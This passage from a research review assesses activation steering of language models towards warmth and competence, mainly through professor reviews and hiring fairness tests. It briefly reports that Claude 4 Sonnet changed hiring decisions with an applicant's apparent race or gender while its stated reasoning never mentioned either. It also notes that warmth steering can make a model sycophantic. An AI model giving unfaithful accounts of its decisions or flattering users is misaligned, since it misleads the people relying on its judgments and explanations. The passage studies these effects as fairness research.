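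Cheng and colleagues could not build a similar measure of competence because they couldn't distinguish competence from the topic of the prompt. They measured status instead, by comparing verbs such as "commanded" and "pleaded". Steering could have the same problem. If it shifts a review from a professor's research to their office hours, a scorer may report lower competence when only the subject has changed. Asking for a review of the same thing each time, such as one lecture, would reduce the risk.

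### The CEO and the intern

Wu and colleagues began by steering Llama 3.3 70B on two example prompts. The warmth prompt asked it to imagine a CEO meeting a stranger on the street. At a steering strength of −50, the CEO was guarded and cautious, and at 50 the CEO was openly friendly and offered to help. The competence prompt asked for a description of an intern presenting a research talk. The intern was hesitant and full of self-doubt at −50, and confident and well organised at 50.

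The changes are easy to see and go in the intended direction. But each example involves only one kind of person, so the first example doesn't show whether steering made the model portray CEOs as warmer or made its tone friendlier overall. The intern changes mostly in self-assurance, which is only one part of competence.

Other research shows that a change of tone is a realistic alternative. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed the warmth of a small Qwen model's own replies by adjusting one number among its activations. The model sometimes became less engaged with its task or broke character. Steering towards a warm tone may also change other traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the directions for warmth and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) overlapped. Steering towards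 warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time made the model less warm, even after the researchers had removed the overlap. Pushing a model towards warmth could therefore make it eager to please, in which case it would praise any professor it reviewed.

### The professor reviews

The main evidence comes from reviews of professors, a task that Wan and Chang had also used. Each prompt specifies the professor's race and gender. The table gives the communal scores that Wu and colleagues report for eight subgroups.

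| Subgroup | α = −30 | α = 0 | α = 30 | Change at −30 | Change at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36.43 | 61.25 | 90.83 | −24.82 | +29.58 |
| White women | 42.36 | 62.29 | 91.88 | −19.93 | +29.58 |
| Black men | 43.33 | 63.33 | 76.77 | −20.00 | +13.44 |
| Black women | 39.38 | 58.45 | 83.81 | −19.07 | +25.36 |
| Hispanic men | 57.02 | 49.38 | 86.43 | +7.65 | +37.05 |
| Hispanic women | 30.89 | 56.31 | 81.76 | −25.42 | +25.45 |
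| Asian men | 34.20 | 61.04 | 91.77 | −26.84 | +30.73 |
| Asian women | 41.88 | 52.29 | 88.42 | −10.41 | +36.13 |

Wu and colleagues report average changes of −17.10 at −30 and +29.17 at 30. The plain averages of the eight rows differ slightly (−17.36 and +28.42), perhaps because some subgroups had more reviews than others. Either way, the average moved a long way in the intended direction. The score rose for all eight subgroups at 30 and fell for seven of them at −30, which is very unlikely to be chance.

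They also report effect sizes of 1.5 and 3.8, which are enormous by the usual standards. These figures can be reproduced from the table by dividing the average of the eight changes by their standard deviation:

17.36 / 11.34 = 1.53 and 28.42 / 7.41 = 3.83

The effect sizes therefore measure how consistent the change was across subgroups. Averaging the reviews within each subgroup hides the ordinary variation between individual reviews, which many readers would expect an effect size to take into account. If individual reviews had a standard deviation of 20 points, for instance, the effect sizes would be about 0.9 and 1.4. Those would still be large, but many steered reviews would score within the normal range.

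At −30, only the reviews of Hispanic men became more communal, although the steering was supposed to make them less so. The other seven subgroups fell by 20.9 points on average, so Hispanic men ended up almost 29 points higher than they would have after an average fall. Wu and colleagues don't comment on this. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which steering towards some concepts had the reverse effect, so the result may be genuine. It could also come from a few damaged texts, since the classifier labels even nonsense as communal or agentic.

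Steering did not bring the subgroups closer together. The difference between the highest and lowest scores was 13.95 points without steering, 15.11 at a strength of 30, and 26.13 at −30. Hispanic men account for most of the increase at −30. When they are excluded, the difference is 11.04 points without steering and 12.44 at −30.

The differences between subgroups did not decrease at a steering strength of 30, which is notable because scores can't go above 100 and should bunch together as they approach that ceiling. The differences are clearer in the share of language that remained agentic. Without steering, this share ranged from 37% for Black men to 51% for Hispanic men. At 30, it ranged from 8% for white women to 23% for Black men, so the highest share went from 1.4 times the lowest to almost three times.

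This doesn't establish that steering increased the group gaps, because some of the differences are probably noise. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of reviews per subgroup. If there were 20, and individual reviews again had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 points between the highest and lowest of eight identical subgroups. The order of the subgroups is another reason for doubt. Black men had the most communal reviews without steering and the least communal at 30, and the correlation between steered and unsteered scores across the eight subgroups is about zero. Either steering changed the subgroups' order or they didn't differ much consistently to begin with.

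The unsteered reviews also didn't show the stereotype that women are more communal, so there was no gender stereotype for steering to reduce. Reviews of men scored slightly higher on average (58.8, against 57.3 for women). Wan and Chang did find the stereotype in reviews by a smaller and older model, Llama 3 8B, where women scored 64.4 and men 58.6. A test of whether steering reduces bias would need a model and a task that reliably show that bias before steering.

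### What a single sentence in the prompt can do

A researcher could also prompt the model for warmer reviews. Wu and colleagues didn't compare steering with prompting, but a rough comparison is possible using results from Wan and Chang, who added a sentence to each prompt telling the model to display no biases in agency across gender or race. The results below are for professor reviews, calculated from the communal scores Wan and Chang published for the same eight subgroups.

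| Model | Average before | Average after | Highest minus lowest before | Highest minus lowest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.6 | 57.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.5 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 13.3 |

The instruction lowered the average communal score in every model, even though it didn't ask for less communal language. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell by 15 points, close to the drop Wu and colleagues achieved by steering a much larger Llama model at −30. The group gap also shrank by two thirds in Llama 3 8B, but it grew in the other two models, so the instruction did not reliably reduce bias.

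Prompting also worked better than steering in one of Li and colleagues' comparisons. Showing LLaMA-7B examples of good answers raised its score for true and informative answers to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for both. Steering can still be worthwhile when prompting works better, because it tests whether the model uses a particular part of its activations. But anyone recommending steering as a practical tool has to show that it does something a sentence in the prompt cannot.

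### Controls for the rest of the claim

Wu and colleagues did not steer along random directions, so it's unclear how much of the effect depends on warmth. General damage to the text is an unlikely explanation, since opposite pushes moved the score in opposite directions. However, a random direction might also make texts more communal when pushed one way and less communal when pushed the other. Steering the same heads along a few dozen random directions, with pushes of the same size, would show how large a change to expect by chance. Steering along a direction built from words for good and bad would test whether the effect comes from general approval.

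They also did not measure fluency. A review that repeated "kind and supportive" in every sentence could score close to 100 on the communal scale, and only a check on the writing would reveal the problem. Li and colleagues' test on ordinary web text would be an easy first check, and people could read a sample of the reviews without knowing which came from the steered model.

There was no numerical test of competence, so the intern example is the only evidence for that dimension. A full test would steer along each direction and score both traits every time. If the two directions are distinct, steering towards either trait should change that trait much more than the other. The communal score can't be used for this because it has to fall whenever agentic language increases.

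Wu and colleagues did not repeat the pairwise questions while steering the model, although those questions defined the scale. Repeating them alongside direct ratings would show whether steering had changed how the groups compare, made them all seem warmer by the same amount, or changed only the model's writing style.

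## Testing whether steering makes decisions fairer, and what it damages

An employer who steers a hiring model towards warmth will want to know whether it now treats people from different groups more equally. SCoUT's professor reviews can't show this, because steering raised the subgroups' scores without narrowing the gaps between them, and because the test used reviews rather than decisions.

### A higher level or a smaller gap

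Suppose a model recommends applicants for interview. It gives each applicant a score s, and the probability of a recommendation is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Two applicants have identical qualifications, but because of a stereotype, the model gives the one from group A a score of 1 and the one from group B a score of 0. The table shows what happens if a researcher changes both scores by the same amount or sets them to the same value.

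| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Add 2 to both scores | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Subtract 2 from both scores | 27% | 12% | 15 points |
| Set both scores to 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

Adding 2 to both scores cuts the difference in recommendation rates from 23 points to 7, but the model still favours group A as much as before. In each of the first three rows, the odds of a recommendation are 2.7 times as high for group A. The percentages move closer only because they can't exceed 100% or fall below zero. If the employer can interview only half the applicants, it will have to rank them by score, and group A will come out ahead just as it did without steering. A fairness test therefore has to report the overall recommendation rate as well as the gap, and ideally compare gaps at the same overall rate.

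Setting a value instead of pushing it uses the formula

x′ = x + (t − u · x) u

where u is the steering direction, scaled to a length of 1, and t is the target. Every applicant's activation then has the value t along that direction. Tam's removal of the partisan direction was the special case where t is zero. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* lets the researcher choose t, which makes it possible to raise the level and close the gap together. In Llama 2 7B Chat, setting the value controlled the model's own traits about as well as pushing did.

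For competence, though, closing the gap this way gives every applicant the same value, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell a strong applicant from a weak one. Steering each group separately avoids this problem. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from everyone in group A and adding 0.5 to everyone in group B would remove the gap and preserve the differences within each group. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) computes a separate steering vector for each group, in one experiment using horror and comedy reviews as the groups and joyfulness as the trait. In hiring, the system would need to know each applicant's group and treat applicants differently because of it, which may be unlawful. Another option is to leave competence unchanged and remove the model's information about the group.

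### Matched applications and fair comparisons

A sound test gives the model pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, such as a name. The result of interest is

change in gap = (A − B with steering) − (A − B without steering)

Pairing applications makes the estimate of the approval gap much more precise. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3-12B assess 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one typically Black name and one typically White name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Because there were so few disagreements, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 if the two sets of applications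 were unrelated.

Even that may be too coarse for recent models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models, using over 24,000 pairs of applications for each. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Researchers therefore can't assume which group a model disadvantages, and steering meant to help one group could widen the gap in a newer model.

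Steering also can't reduce a gap that doesn't appear in the test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real IT résumés with the names changed. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the racial gaps were below 2 points in the four open-weight models they tested. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

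Fairness tests should include signs of group membership other than names, and cover more than two groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models in a Singaporean setting and found that they inferred ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised résumés and gender from the hobbies. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. The training that turns a model into an assistant had moved its internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and its representations of race and gender towards higher odds. A steering method tested only on race could therefore miss harm to disabled applicants.

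The same applications should go through the model under at least four conditions:

1. No steering.
2. Steering along the chosen direction, at a strength fixed in advance.
3. Steering along several random directions with pushes of the same size.
4. No steering, but a sentence in the prompt asking for equal treatment.

The researcher should collect written assessments as well as decisions, because a model could describe two applicants in equally warm terms and still choose the same one every time. Testing applicants both separately and side by side also makes sense, since the effect of fine-tuning for equal ratings did not reliably carry over from one format to the other in the dialect study. Asking the model for its reasons can't replace these tests, because its answer may omit what changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with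 the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Finally, the test needs to check that the model still works, for example by asking general knowledge questions or measuring how much probability it gives to valid answers. Forcing the model to choose between fixed answers can hide that steering has stopped it from answering the question. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except the two that stood for approval and denial, so the model always produced a decision. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probability of those two tokens before blocking could fall below 50%, which means that without blocking the model would more often than not have written something else.

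### Steering competence in a hiring task

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) ran the closest test of how competence steering affects decisions. They computed an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences in which the writer is a beginner from the average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". They steered three small models along this direction while the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. The table shows the share of applicants hired.

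| Model | Less expertise | No steering | More expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering clearly changed the overall hiring rate. Its effect on gaps between groups is unknown, because Fuentes and Mueller give hiring rates by race and gender only for the unsteered models, where they found no significant differences. Even with those rates, Llama's upward result could hardly have revealed a gap, because at a 98.9% hiring rate the model rejected only about 5 of 444 applications, too few to compare four groups. Steering downwards would be a better test because it brings the rate closer to half.

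The results also leave some doubt about whether expertise was responsible. Steering Llama toward either collaboration or adaptability raised its hiring rate to 100%. Steering against them lowered the rate only to 85.4% and 88.5%, respectively, while steering against expertise lowered it to 41.2%, so the directions are not equivalent. But without steering, the applicants Llama rejected often scored slightly higher on the expertise direction than those it hired. Steering along a direction can change a model's decisions even if ordinary differences along that direction don't explain the decisions it makes without steering.

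Fuentes and Mueller also scored the reading level of answers to work-related questions, using word length, sentence length and how common the words are. Steering towards expertise raised the reading level. Without steering, the models tended to write more complex answers for users who said they had a high income than for users with a low income. This is a difference in treatment, although a simpler answer isn't necessarily worse. The reading level hardly differed by race or gender.

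### Removing or varying group identity

Three other studies test decisions more thoroughly, but they change the model's information about a person's race or gender, not the warmth or competence it attributes to people.

Karvonen and Marks removed this information. They found a race direction and a gender direction in each layer by comparing average activations for invented applicants from the two groups. While the model read the real résumés, they set the value along each direction to the midpoint between the group averages, at every token and layer. In preliminary tests, setting the value to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is less disruptive because it is close to the values the model normally computes. If the group averages were 40 and 42, for example, setting the value to 41 would change it much less than setting it to zero.

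With realistic prompts, interview rates had differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black over White and female over male applicants. The intervention usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés signalled race only through a college affiliation, such as Howard or Georgetown, even though the directions came from applications that stated or implied race in other ways. When the unsteered model had no gap, the intervention changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that the intervention can close a gap without changing the average acceptance rate much.

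The intervention also compared favourably with prompting. Every realistic prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the gaps still appeared. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for reasoning before the decision removed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points, but a gap came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Karvonen and Marks could not apply the intervention to these models because their weights aren't public.

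Steering reduced general ability more in some models than in others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the score fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to look for bias instead of removing it. They moved each activation to a neutral point on a race or gender direction, then pushed it by different amounts towards either end and recorded how the decisions changed. They defined the model's sensitivity as the slope of that change. They tested the method on simulated court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions.

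In credit scoring, steering revealed a bias that a simpler test had missed. Changing an applicant's stated gender moved Llama-3.1-8B's rate of "bad credit" predictions by only 0.7 points, but the sensitivity to steering was 5.1, with more "bad credit" predictions towards the male end. Cyberey and colleagues then removed the stated gender and gave applicants names used almost exclusively by men or by women. The prediction rates differed by 4.3 points in the same direction, so the bias also appears without steering.

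The court cases are harder to interpret. The model had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one quoted remark. The table shows how much more often it convicted when the defendant was Black, or when steering pushed towards the Black end of the direction. The steering column is a slope, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

| Model | Dialect of the remark | Race stated in the prompt | Steering |
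|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 |

All four models convicted Black defendants less often when the prompt stated their race, but steering the models towards the Black end of a race direction raised convictions. Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that tests based on changing the prompt are unreliable. They point out that a second race direction, built from different texts, gave effects with the same signs as the first, although Saul-7B's sensitivity fell to 4.6. Alternatively, stating the defendant's race may trigger a correction that steering bypasses. If so, both results are real, and the steering result doesn't predict how these models would treat a defendant whose race is stated in the prompt.

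They also estimated how much of the variation in credit predictions came from legitimate factors, such as credit history and length of employment. For the five most important factors in each model, steering along the gender direction changed these shares by no more than 0.01, while adding names to the applications changed them by up to 0.07. This check would suit any study of steering. A test of competence steering, for example, could check whether the model still gives experience and qualifications the same weight.

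Tripathy and Buckmann did the opposite of Karvonen and Marks and added racial information to a model whose decisions were equal. They computed the average difference between Gemma's activations for Black and White names, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it while the model assessed White applicants. Doing this in some middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering Black applicants towards the White average had much less effect in Gemma, but in Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about Black applicants were easier to flip. Steering that might reduce a stereotype can therefore also create or strengthen one.

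Their control is weaker than it looks. Their placebo was the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, and it flipped far fewer decisions. But it was also much smaller, so multiplying it by the same number gave a smaller push. Steering along random directions with equally large pushes would show how many of the denials depended on race.

### Whether a direction is specific

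The remaining evidence on specificity and side effects is about how the model itself writes and reasons. None of it measures the warmth or competence a model ascribes to social groups, but it shows how the same technique can go wrong.

A steering direction may work through something broader than its name suggests, and comparing it with random directions can't rule this out. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing it with a direction built the same way for a rival concept. They tried to make three models reason about dilemmas either as Kantians, who judge an act by the rule it follows, or as utilitarians, who judge it by the welfare it produces. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on each framework.

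Instructions in the prompt separated the two frameworks well. Asking for one raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes together came to between 0.75 and 1. The two steering vectors had nearly the same effect as each other, differing by at most a few hundredths on each score. At the stronger setting, they produced word-for-word identical answers in between a twentieth and a third of cases. Xu and Sun built each vector by comparing an instruction to apply a framework with a neutral instruction, so it mostly captured the request to apply some framework. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished the two frameworks. Vectors built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did push the text in different directions.

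When testing a warmth direction, the natural comparison is a competence direction. Suppose steering along the warmth direction raises the warmth score of a set of reviews by 20 points, a random direction raises it by 1, and a competence direction raises it by 18. Only 2 of the 20 points are specific to warmth, even though the warmth direction has a much larger effect than the random one. The other 18 may come from general approval.

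Side effects can also occur in only one direction. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, which concerns the model's own tone, the unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering towards warmth alone raised warmth to 66.0 and left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5. Steering away from sycophancy cut it to 46.0, but warmth also fell to 26.5. Testing only the effect of steering towards warmth would have made the two traits look independent.

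### Damage to the rest of the output

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers out of 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

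These averages probably overstate the damage from careful steering, because they include every strength Bas and Novak tried, from 1 to 20, and many of those were plainly too high. Coherence fell steadily as the strength rose, while the intended trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. A fair comparison would use the best strength for each behaviour, chosen using a separate set of questions.

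The damage also has to be weighed against how well steering worked, which depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the intended trait, slightly higher than prompting the same model, which scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Warmth of tone resembles a personality trait, so it may be easier to steer. A belief about what lawyers are like is closer to knowledge, and a method that makes a model sound agreeable may not change it.

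It would help to know in advance whether a direction will work. Bas and Novak found no relationship between success and how far apart the positive and negative examples were (a correlation of −0.05). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong one, with a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. Their measure also takes into account how much the examples vary:

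signal-to-noise ratio = squared distance between the two averages / total variance within the two sets

Two averages can be far apart and still give an unreliable steering direction if the examples behind them are widely scattered. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. They also defined success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steadily steering shifted a model's preference between two set answers, while Bas and Novak scored free text. A researcher could compute the ratio of distance to scatter for the warmest and coldest groups before steering, but a high ratio would not show that the writing stays fluent. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test fluency.

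*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* made a Qwen model's own replies more distant by changing one number in its activations. On a scale from 1 to 5, three AI raters scored the distance at about 1.1 without steering and between 2.6 and 3.0 with it. Changing randomly chosen numbers in the same layer raised the score to as much as 2.0, so for one rater, random changes produced nearly half the effect.

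On ordinary assistant tasks, the steered model scored almost as well as the unsteered one (3.97 compared with 4.06). But when prompted to play a person texting a friend, it sometimes failed to answer questions. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered model answered correctly in all three attempts, while the steered model did so in one and sometimes replied that nobody cares about maths. Whenever it gave a number, the number was right. A standard test of ability could miss this kind of damage, so testing also has to use the prompts and tasks of the system that will run the steered model.
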